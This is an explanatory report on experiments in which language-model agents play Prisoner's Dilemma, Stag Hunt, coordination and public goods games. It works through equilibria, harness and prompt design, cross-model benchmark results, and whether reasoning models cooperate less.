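# Language-model agents in social-dilemma and coordination games: differences between models, and play that does not reach equilibrium

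## The games, their equilibria, and how language models are made to play them

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Since 2023, researchers have used some of its smallest games to test agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into a model and a harness, the ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, processes the answers and calls the model repeatedly. The textbook distinguishes agents that assist a user from agents that interact with one another, but in practice assisting soon leads to interacting. When one person's agent negotiates the sale of a used car with the buyer's agent, the two work for different people and neither controls the outcome alone.

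Most benchmarks test one model alone, on exam questions or programming tasks, so their scores miss behavior that appears only when agents interact. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, describe one mechanism behind such behavior. Each agent's action becomes part of the text that the other agent's model receives next, so a small fluctuation can grow over several rounds. Games let an experimenter study this under controlled conditions. The experimenter knows exactly what each choice is worth, and game theory predicts how players would act if they cared only about points. But games are less realistic, since choosing A or B ten times is very different from haggling over a car.

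This report mainly covers two overlapping groups of games, social dilemmas and coordination games. In a social dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off if nobody cooperates. A coordination game has several equilibria (stable combinations of choices, defined exactly below), and players do well only if their choices fit together. In their survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the broader term "mixed-motive" for any setting in which agents balance their own payoff against a shared one. They consider most realistic multi-agent settings to be of this kind.

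### Four games from four numbers

Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. A is the cooperative action. Four payoffs describe the whole game. Each player gets R if both choose A and P if both choose B. If the choices differ, the player who chose B gets T and the player who chose A gets S. The letters come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they stand for reward, punishment, temptation and the sucker's payoff.

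Lorè and colleagues made four games by putting the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different orders, which keeps the scale the same and changes only the incentives.

| Game | R (both A) | S (A against B) | T (B against A) | P (both B) | Equilibria of a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | BB |
| Snowdrift, or Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | AB, BA, and a mix with A one third of the time |
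| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | AA, BB, and a mix with A one third of the time |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | AA |

Three definitions are enough to work out the last column. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A dominated action is one that earns less than some other action whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. With two actions, a player finds the best response by comparing R with T if the partner plays A, and S with P if the partner plays B.

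In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses A or B. If the other player chooses A, B earns 5 points and A earns 3. If the other player chooses B, B earns 1 point and A earns 0. B earns more in both cases, so A is a dominated action and BB is the only equilibrium. The dilemma is that each player earns 1 point at BB, although both would earn 3 at AA.

In Harmony, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A dominates B. Playing A earns 5 rather than 1 if the other player chooses A, and 3 rather than 0 if the other player chooses B, so both players should choose A. Their interests do not conflict, which makes Harmony useful as a control. A model that often plays B in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be trying to earn points. If it also often plays B in Harmony, where B always earns less, the experimenter should start to doubt that the payoffs drive its choices.

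In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would rather wait in the car while the other shovels, but if neither shovels, both stay stuck. If the partner shovels (A), the best response is to wait (B), for a payoff of 5 instead of 3. If the partner waits, the best response is to shovel, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Neither action is dominated, and the two pure-strategy equilibria are AB and BA, in which one driver does all the shoveling.

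There is a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a choice by chance, with fixed probabilities, a mixed strategy. Say the partner plays A with probability p. Then the average payoffs are:

- for A: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- for B: 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p

A player is willing to randomize between A and B only if both earn the same on average. Setting 1 + 2p equal to 5p gives p = 1/3. If both players choose A one third of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and each earns an average of 5/3 points per round, well below the 3 points each would earn if both always chose A.

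Stag Hunt comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together (A) or catch a hare alone (B). A player does best by matching the other's choice, since A earns 5 against A while B earns 3, and B earns 1 against B while A earns 0. Both AA and BB are therefore equilibria, but both players earn more at AA. If the other player chooses A with probability p, A earns 5p on average and B earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. The two are equal at p = 1/3.

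In Snowdrift, B becomes the better choice once partners play A more than a third of the time, which pushes a population back towards the mix. In Stag Hunt, by contrast, A becomes the better choice above that threshold, so one third is a tipping point between everyone playing A and everyone playing B. With these payoffs the tipping point is low. Against a partner who chose by tossing a fair coin, A would earn 2.5 on average and B only 2. Players can therefore reach a high cooperation rate (the share of all decisions that are cooperative) without much confidence that their partners will cooperate.

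The table also shows why a cooperation rate means little without the name of the game. Two agents that both play A in every round are at an equilibrium of the single-round game in Stag Hunt and Harmony. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift they are not, because either could gain 2 points in any round by switching to B.

### Battle of the Sexes and the public goods game

In the four games above, both players face the same payoffs, but in Battle of the Sexes they don't. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) gives 10 points to the player whose favourite they both pick, 7 to the other, and nothing to either if they pick differently. Going to the football together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the ballet together. In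 the mixed equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, which leaves the partner indifferent between the two options. The pair then meets slightly less than half the time, and each player averages about 4.1 points, compared with at least 7 when they coordinate.

The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups. Suppose three players have 6 points each and can either keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all three. A player who puts in 6 points adds 12 to the doubled pot but gets back only a third of that, 4 points, and so loses 2 points whatever the others do. Contributing is therefore a dominated action, and in the only equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone keeps 6. If all three contribute, everyone gets 12. If only two contribute, they get 8 each, and the third player,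 who free-rides, gets 14.

### One round, ten rounds, and not knowing how many

Players can meet once, in a one-shot game, or many times, in a repeated game. The round that is repeated is called the stage game. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule for choosing an action after every possible history of play, and an equilibrium is an equilibrium of the whole sequence of rounds. The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of rounds. If the partner has two possible moves in each round, a full strategy for ten rounds specifies what to do after each of 1,023 sequences of the partner's moves, including the empty sequence before round one, and an experimenter who watches one game sees only ten of those choices.

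Repetition also lets players take turns. In Battle of the Sexes, a couple that alternates between football and ballet averages 8.5 points each. Each evening's outcome is an equilibrium of the stage game, so neither player gains by breaking the pattern. Alternating between AB and BA averages 3 points each in Snowdrift, the same as constant AA, but 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is less than constant AA gives.

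Equilibrium play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose two players know that it lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten, their choices can't affect any later round, so both play B. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that nothing they do then will change round ten, and they play B again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. When the players know the number of rounds, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore BB in every round.

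When players don't know which round is the last, they can't use backward induction. Cooperation can then be part of an equilibrium if the players value future rounds enough, a result known as the folk theorem. Textbooks usually model this uncertainty as a fixed probability that the game continues after each round. Experiments with language models are often less precise. Lorè and colleagues wrote in their prompts that the number of rounds was undetermined and stopped every game after ten, so players had no probability to use in their calculations.

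The last distinction is between self-play, where copies of the same model play every role, and cross-play, where different models play each other. Hao and colleagues use "self-play" for a training method in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. The tests here involve no training, so self-play means only that a model plays with copies of itself.

### A trial, step by step

Lorè and colleagues published their prompts and parsing rules in full, so their experiment is a good one to walk through. They tested four open-weight models in self-play: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The paper dates from September 2026, but these models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were far behind the best systems of that time.

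A game starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before anything else. The prompt opens with a framing, the story in which the game is presented. The researchers used one neutral framing and five that cast the two players as competing firms, companies in a regulated industry, friends, colleagues or nations. The goal comes next. In the neutral framing, the agent is told to get the highest total score it can, and reminded that the counterpart is trying to do the same, which may hurt the agent's score. This reminder suits the Prisoner's Dilemma but is misleading in Harmony, where a counterpart seeking points plays A, which can only help the agent.

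The payoffs follow in English sentences, one for each of the four combinations. The researchers left out the name of the game, presumably because any model's training data includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt ends with an instruction to answer with a single letter. Oddly, it also includes an instruction to reason step by step, although a model that may only reply "A" or "B" cannot write out its reasoning.

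After each round, the harness adds each agent's choice, the points from that round, and the running total to the conversation. This text is an agent's only memory, since a language model keeps nothing between calls. The harness calls the two agents one after the other but withholds the first agent's choice until the second has answered, so their moves are effectively simultaneous.

The harness then turns the reply into an action. It accepts a bare "A" or "B", and in a longer reply it takes the first A or B that stands alone as a word. If it finds neither, it records B and flags an error. These rules can distort results. A reply that began "A cautious player would choose B" would be recorded as A. The fallback is riskier, because B is the uncooperative action and a model that often gave unreadable answers would look selfish. Lorè and colleagues checked for this. Only 39 of their 19,200 games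 contained an error. They excluded those games from the main analysis, and including them did not change which results were statistically significant.

The effects of labels and order are harder to dismiss. In the experiment of Lorè and colleagues, the cooperative action is always called A and always comes first. Akata and colleagues had found that several small open models of an earlier generation picked the first option more than 95% of the time, whichever option it was. A model with that bias would appear to cooperate almost always in this experiment. Lorè and colleagues did not rerun their games with the labels swapped, and they name this as an open question.

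Chance enters through the sampling temperature. At each step a language model assigns a score z to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software turns the scores into probabilities. With only the tokens A and B in play and temperature τ, the probability of A is

e^(z_A/τ) / (e^(z_A/τ) + e^(z_B/τ)).

Suppose a model would answer A 60% of the time at temperature 1. At 0.8, the setting Lorè and colleagues used, it would answer A about 62% of the time, and at 0 it would always give its most likely answer, A. Akata and colleagues ran all their models at 0, which makes results easy to repeat but means a single call cannot produce anything like the one-third mix of Snowdrift. In self-play, it also puts the AB and BA equilibria of Snowdrift out of reach, because two copies with identical prompts return the same letter in round one, see the same history, and keep matching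 each other in later rounds. Reaching those equilibria requires a difference in the prompts or some randomness.

At a sampling temperature above zero, a model can play the same game differently each time, so researchers have to repeat it. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 pairs of agents for every combination of model, game and framing, once without communication and once with each agent sending a one-sentence message before every choice. Four models, four games, six framings and two communication conditions make 192 combinations, for a total of 19,200 games.

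### From Axelrod's tournaments to GPT-4

The method is much older than language models. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) described a tournament in which computer programs, most of them from experts in game theory, played the repeated game against each other. The simplest of the 14 entries, tit for tat, won. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. According to Axelrod's account on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, it also won a second tournament with 62 entries. In that tournament, the players did not know how long a match would last.

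Tit for tat became famous as a recipe for cooperation, but later work has weakened that claim somewhat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and reproduced tit for tat's victory, but they also found that the original field of entrants was especially favourable to it. According to *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the same project, tit for tat did not win a far bigger tournament, in which the best of Axelrod's second-round entries came only 16th. Machine learning had produced most of the top strategies. How well a strategy does depends on which others it plays against, and this is equally true of language models in cross-play. Anyone could read the strategies of Axelrod's entrants in their code, but researchers have to infer a language model's strategy from its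 play.

The first tests of language models in repeated games are now dated. Phelps and Russell (2025) studied GPT-3.5 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with tit-for-tat scenarios. The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (May 2023) reported on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its final version, by Akata and colleagues, covers GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. In 1,224 games from six families, each model played ten rounds against every other model and itself. The prompts used the neutral labels J and F and stated that there would be ten rounds. GPT-4 scored best overall, with 85% of the points it could have earned if both players had always acted to maximize its score. This measure favors defection, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player earns the maximum by defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating.

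The study became well known for its closer look at two games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 8, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 5, GPT-4 played against a simple program that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round. After the program's defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Rewording the prompt, relabelling the options and changing the cover story made little difference, but GPT-4 did return to cooperating when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

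In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 played against a program that alternates between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so the two coordinated only half the time, although when researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round five onwards. When they had it make that prediction before each choice, it began to take turns. In games with 195 human participants, this extra step raised the participants' scores in Battle of the Sexes and left them about the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

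GPT-4's constant defection matches the equilibrium for a game of ten known rounds, in which both players defect every time, but backward induction seems an unlikely explanation for it. Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was reasoning from the length of the game. It played no differently in the last round, and it did not change its play when they varied the probability that the game would continue, though human players often do.

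## How much behaviour varies between models and between games

Results from GPT-4 alone can't show whether other models would be as unforgiving, or whether GPT-4 would be unforgiving in other games. Researchers have since tested many models in many games. GAMA-Bench, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, was an early example. The studies of 2026 are larger and include newer models. All of them report big differences between models, though "difference" doesn't mean the same thing in every study.

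### What it means for models to differ

One model may cooperate more than another on average across all the games in a test. Which model cooperates more may depend on the game. For example, the more cooperative model in the Prisoner's Dilemma may be the less cooperative one in Stag Hunt. Two models may also react differently to the same change in the prompt, with one cooperating more when told to be rational and the other cooperating less.

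An average says nothing about the order in each game. Here are cooperation rates for two invented models:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Model Y | 10% | 80% | 45% |

X and Y cooperate about equally often on average, but X is the better partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Y in Stag Hunt. Y's play looks consistent with maximising its own points and expecting others to do the same. X's play is more puzzling, because it cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where that lowers its own score, but often refuses to in Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff. Caution doesn't explain this, because cooperating alone gives the lowest payoff in both games.

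### Stories with high stakes

Real models show the same reversal. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from December 2025, on 1,535 scenarios in which two decision-makers face one of six two-by-two games. The scenarios are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 selected the 604 entries that involve several parties whose choices affect each other, matched each entry to the games it could fit, wrote a scenario for each match and then filtered out the weak ones. An earlier version of the benchmark, *GT-HarmBench*, had 2,009 scenarios and an overall result of 62%, compared with 61% in the later version.

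In one scenario, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The text describes the four possible outcomes in words, without numbers or game-theory terms. One copy of a model reads the story from the minister's side and recommends an action, and a second copy does the same for the rival. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended going ahead with the weapons.

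The pair succeeds if its two actions give the highest possible sum of payoffs for the two players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies must cooperate, so the success rate is lower than the cooperation rate of a single copy. In Coordination, the players only need to choose the same action, and it doesn't matter which one. The table below gives success rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Battle of the Sexes | Coordination | All scenarios |
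|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 68% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 44% | 78% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 71% | 79% | 37% | 73% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 40% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% | 57% | 89% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% | 50% | 85% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 50% | 88% | 35% |
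| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 44% | 38% | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% | 47% | 80% | 61% |

The sixth game, No Conflict, works like Harmony and serves as a control. Every model scored at least 96% on it.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both succeed in 63% of all scenarios and in 91% of the Chicken scenarios, but GPT-5.2 is far ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma and far behind in Stag Hunt. Their overall tie depends on the mix of scenarios, nearly a third of which are Prisoner's Dilemmas. If all six games counted equally, Gemini 3 Flash would lead by 73% to 67%. In 42% of the Stag Hunt scenarios, both copies of GPT-5.2 chose the safe option, which is also an equilibrium but the worse one, so its low score there is not mainly due to the copies failing to match.

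*The Multi-Agent Minefield*, the team's blog post about the earlier version, compares the overall score of 61% with 25% for random choices. The 25% figure is right for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, where one outcome in four is best. In Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, two of the four outcomes are equally good, so random choices would succeed half the time. The models' average of 47% in Battle of the Sexes is therefore no better than chance.

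All these scores come from games between copies of the same model. Because each copy answers once and knows nothing about its partner, Cobben and colleagues could pair different models afterwards using the recorded answers. Mixed pairs succeeded in 57% of scenarios, compared with 63% for copies of one model measured the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the most, 21 points, because it often cooperated with partners that defected. In Battle of the Sexes, mixed pairs did 6 points better than copies of one model. Two copies tend to insist on their own favourite outcomes, while a different model is more likely to give way.

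### The same scenarios in other words

When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs to the stories as numbers, success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by an average of 10.6 points across 14 models. Few models were near that average. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B fell by 15 to 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast improved.

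Removing the story had a much larger effect. When models saw only a payoff table and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma dropped to about zero for 12 of the 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98% to zero. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which fell from 79% to 29%, and Llama 3.3 70B, which fell from 84% to 8%. So the wide spread in the table's first column appears only when the game has a story.

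The story and the bare payoff table are arguably different decisions, so a model that chooses differently in each is not necessarily inconsistent. The stories involve patients, voters and people living near a war, who are absent from the bare table, and the payoffs count only the two decision-makers. A model that recommends limits on autonomous weapons may be protecting those outsiders, not cooperating with the rival minister.

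The bare tables also cast doubt on the good score of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that beat GPT-5.2 on the stories. In No Conflict, where one option is better whatever the partner does, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. Its results in the other bare games are consistent with giving the same label nearly every time. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to name the type of game. Llama 3.2 3B was right 11% of the time, worse than random guessing among six types, and GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time. Evidently a model can do well on the stories without understanding the game, perhaps by recommending whatever sounds responsible.

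The order of the options matters as well. In Coordination, most models pick the first option. This makes sense if the partner sees the same list, because the first option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious meeting point a focal point. Shuffling the order lowered success by 10.5 points on average. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, while Qwen3 30B lost 21.

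In their last tests, on six models, Cobben and colleagues added a few sentences about an institution, such as a mediator, a contract or a payment for cooperating. (CoopEval, a benchmark of social dilemmas without stories, tests similar devices.) A mediator who recommends the cooperative action raised success by 31 points. Over all five devices, the gain ranged from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2. In Chicken, two of the devices led to more crashes. After reading that the other side had promised to swerve, models often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% of scenarios to 26%. With a binding contract instead of a promise, crashes rose to 38%. Driving on is the best response to someone who is sure to swerve, but both copies of the model had read the same thing about each other, so they could both drive on and crash.

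### Copies that cannot talk

Two copies of a model share the habits they learned in training, which might partly replace communication. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models. Each model saw a payoff table, was told that its counterpart ran the same model, and had to maximise its own reward in a single round. It answered with a probability for each action. The seven kinds of game included familiar ones and anti-coordination, in which both players gain by choosing different actions. Most had versions ranging from two to ten actions per player. The researchers rotated the labels so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

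They compare each pair's joint payoff, the sum for both players, with what it would be at a Nash equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, so they take the worst symmetric one, meaning the worst in which both players follow the same rule. A search through all the cells of the table finds the equilibria in pure strategies, and a standard algorithm finds the mixed ones. If a is the pair's expected joint payoff, N the baseline, O the best joint payoff in the table and W the worst, the score is

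- (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N
- (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N

A score of 0 means the pair did as well as the baseline, 1 is the best possible result, and −1 is the worst.

For example, in a Battle of the Sexes game, a player might get 3 for meeting at their own favourite place and 2 for meeting at the other player's. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks their favourite with probability 3/5 and earns 1.2 on average, so N is 2.4. If the players meet, their joint payoff is 5 and they score 1. If both choose their own favourites, they get nothing and score −1.

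The baseline is much easier to beat in some games than in others. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1), the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives N = 2, and the best joint payoff is 6. Two players who choose by coin toss have an average joint payoff of 4.5 and score 0.63, compared with 0.31 in the earlier Stag Hunt. The benchmark uses other payoffs, but whenever mutual defection has the lowest joint payoff, any pair that doesn't always defect will score above zero. A positive score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore weak evidence that a model reasoned about its partner.

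Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the baseline in nearly every game. Gemini got the best possible joint payoff in five of the seven. GPT-5.6 scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four games but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and Battle of the Sexes. The other 11 were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their results depended heavily on the game. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, for example, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in Stag Hunt and the public goods game.

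In anti-coordination the result reverses, and several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Suppose each player gets 1 point if the two choices differ and nothing if they match. Scores are measured against a baseline in which both players toss a coin and so differ half the time. Having the same favourite answer helps two copies of a model coordinate in Stag Hunt, but here it makes their choices always match, which gives a score of −1.

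Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of any signal that could distinguish the copies. I don't think that can be the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86 in the same game.

Two copies that get identical prompts and choose A with probability p will choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p). This is never more than one half, so on average they cannot beat the baseline, and the prompts of copies that did beat it must have differed. The likely difference is that one copy was Player 1 and the other Player 2. If both copies work out that Player 1 should take the first option and Player 2 the second, they always choose differently. The smaller models probably had the same labels but didn't use them to coordinate.

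Size did not predict success among the open models. Mistral 7B did better on average than DeepSeek-R1 14B, which is twice as large. Sinishaw and colleagues suspect that training data or instruction tuning matters more than the number of parameters. Consistency may also play a part. A model that always gives the same answer does better when copies of it have to match and worse when they have to differ, so greater consistency need not raise its average. Size may well matter beyond 14 billion parameters, however, because the two commercial models, which are presumably much larger, were clearly the best.

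Success in two-player games did not carry over to team games. In these games, two teams of two or three agents play each other, and payoffs depend only on how many members of each team choose each action. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B led in most games, although Gemma 4 e4B had scored −0.88 in the two-player Battle of the Sexes. With three actions, nearly every model fell below the baseline in nearly every game. The two commercial models were not tested in teams because of the cost, so it is unknown whether they would keep their advantage.

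*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) studied seven frontier models over more than 200,000 decisions. It found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. This fits the argument that if my partner will do whatever I do, we will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Models differ in how far they follow that argument, though. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave models information about how similar the other agent was to them, and found drastic differences in how they responded.

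### Ten rounds and many partners

Repeated games add another source of variation, because a model can respond to its partner's earlier moves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them played for ten rounds. The prompts used neutral labels in random order, included no story and stated the number of rounds. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games.

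Cooperation rates in those ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates in the coordination games varied much less, from 62% to 85%. Affonso concludes that models have converged in competitive and coordination skills but still vary in their willingness to cooperate. Part of the convergence comes from the measure, which counts any match as coordination, even when both players choose the worse option. Models also look more alike on that measure in the stories of Cobben and colleagues. Depending on the model, pairs reached one of the two Stag Hunt equilibria in 49% to 92% of scenarios, but reached the better one in 20% to 85%.

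Models with similar average cooperation rates could play very differently from round to round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time even in the tenth and last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 56%, still cooperated 54% of the time in round nine but never in round ten. Llama 3.3 70B rewarded defection, cooperating more often after its partner had defected (22%) than after its partner had cooperated (14%).

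The comparison between large and small models is weakened by differences in their partners. Nine larger models played only against fixed programs such as tit for tat, while the 16 others also played each other. Most models cooperate far more after a partner cooperates than after it defects, so their cooperation rates depend on their partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded its choices, compared with only 50% for partners of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection. At those rates, with partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, which would close nearly half the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because a program like tit for tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates first.

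### Family traits, or combinations of model, game and wording

Developers train the models in a family in similar ways, so the variation may reflect a stable tendency to cooperate that each family acquires in training. If so, models should rank in roughly the same order of cooperativeness from game to game, models in the same family should play alike, and a new version should play much like the old one. Alternatively, behaviour may depend on the combination of model, game and wording, in which case no single score can summarise it. Rankings should then change with the game, and the same instruction should make some models more cooperative and others less.

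The evidence partly supports the idea that each model has a general disposition to cooperate. Across the 15 models that Cobben and colleagues tested, success in the Prisoner's Dilemma correlates at about 0.5 with success in both Stag Hunt and Chicken, so a model's score in the Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in each of the other two. But the correlation between Stag Hunt and Chicken is close to zero, which is hard to explain by a single willingness to cooperate. Chance in sampling doesn't explain why the models rank differently from game to game, because repeated runs gave the same answer about 92% of the time.

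The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family behave alike. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared six models in Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma and found consistent "strategic signatures" within families. In Affonso's data, four larger Claude models all cooperate between 69% and 71.5% of the time, but the two Haiku models cooperate only about 40% of the time. Models from the other big developers show no such consistency. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6% (GPT-5 Mini), while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over a few versions.

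The published rates don't fully support Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor of cooperation. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among the 25 models, but sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Training probably affects how each model cooperates, but not in the same way for every version from one company.

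Comparing the same models across studies gives even stronger evidence against the idea that a model's behaviour is a fixed trait. The first two columns below show how often both copies of a model cooperated in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and the third shows the cooperation rate in repeated games. Because these measures differ, only the order of the models is directly comparable across columns, not the rates.

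| Model | Story, one round (Cobben and colleagues) | Payoffs only, one round (Cobben and colleagues) | Payoffs only, repeated (Affonso) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | not tested | 56% |

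Llama 3.3 70B ranks near the top in games with stories but well below both Gemini models in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.5 never reached mutual cooperation in the single-round game without a story, yet it cooperated in the first round of every repeated game. The difference makes sense if it expects its partner to reciprocate, but calling the model cooperative would correctly predict its results in only two of the three columns.

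Za and colleagues found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so a user who wants to steer an agent with such an instruction would have to know which family it belongs to. In Affonso's study, turning on reasoning mode hardly changed the average cooperation rate of two of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without it and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%.

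Despite this variation, a model's behaviour is partly predictable. Za and colleagues also tried to forecast how a model would act in new scenarios after observing it in only 5 to 10 others. Their method explained 51% of the variance on average and 70% at best. Purely random play could not be forecast this way, though play driven by a single strong trait should be easier to forecast. The evidence is consistent with each version of a model having its own habits within a particular kind of situation. Someone choosing an agent for negotiations would learn more from ten trial negotiations, run with the exact version and wording they plan to use, than from the developer's name or the model's average over six games.

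## Whether stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative

Reasoning might explain some of these differences. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. These models beat their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but several studies found that they made worse partners. The argument for a link runs as follows:

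1. A model that reasons better sees that defection pays more in a single round.
2. It therefore defects more often.
3. Groups of such models therefore earn less than groups of weaker ones.

The first step is hardly in doubt for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is a dominated action. The second assumes that the model aims to earn points for itself. The third assumes that members who defect in a single round will keep defecting when they meet again.

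### The studies of 2025

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether language models show a pattern found in an experiment with people, in which those who decided quickly contributed more to a public good than those who took their time. Psychologists still dispute what the human result means. In the paper's version of the public goods game, four players each keep or contribute 100 points. Contributions are doubled and split equally among the four, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back.

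GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single-round trials when it answered immediately. When it first had to write out five or six steps of reasoning, the contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared four models with their reasoning counterparts, again in 100 single-round trials per game. The table gives cooperation rates.

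| Models compared | Prisoner's Dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

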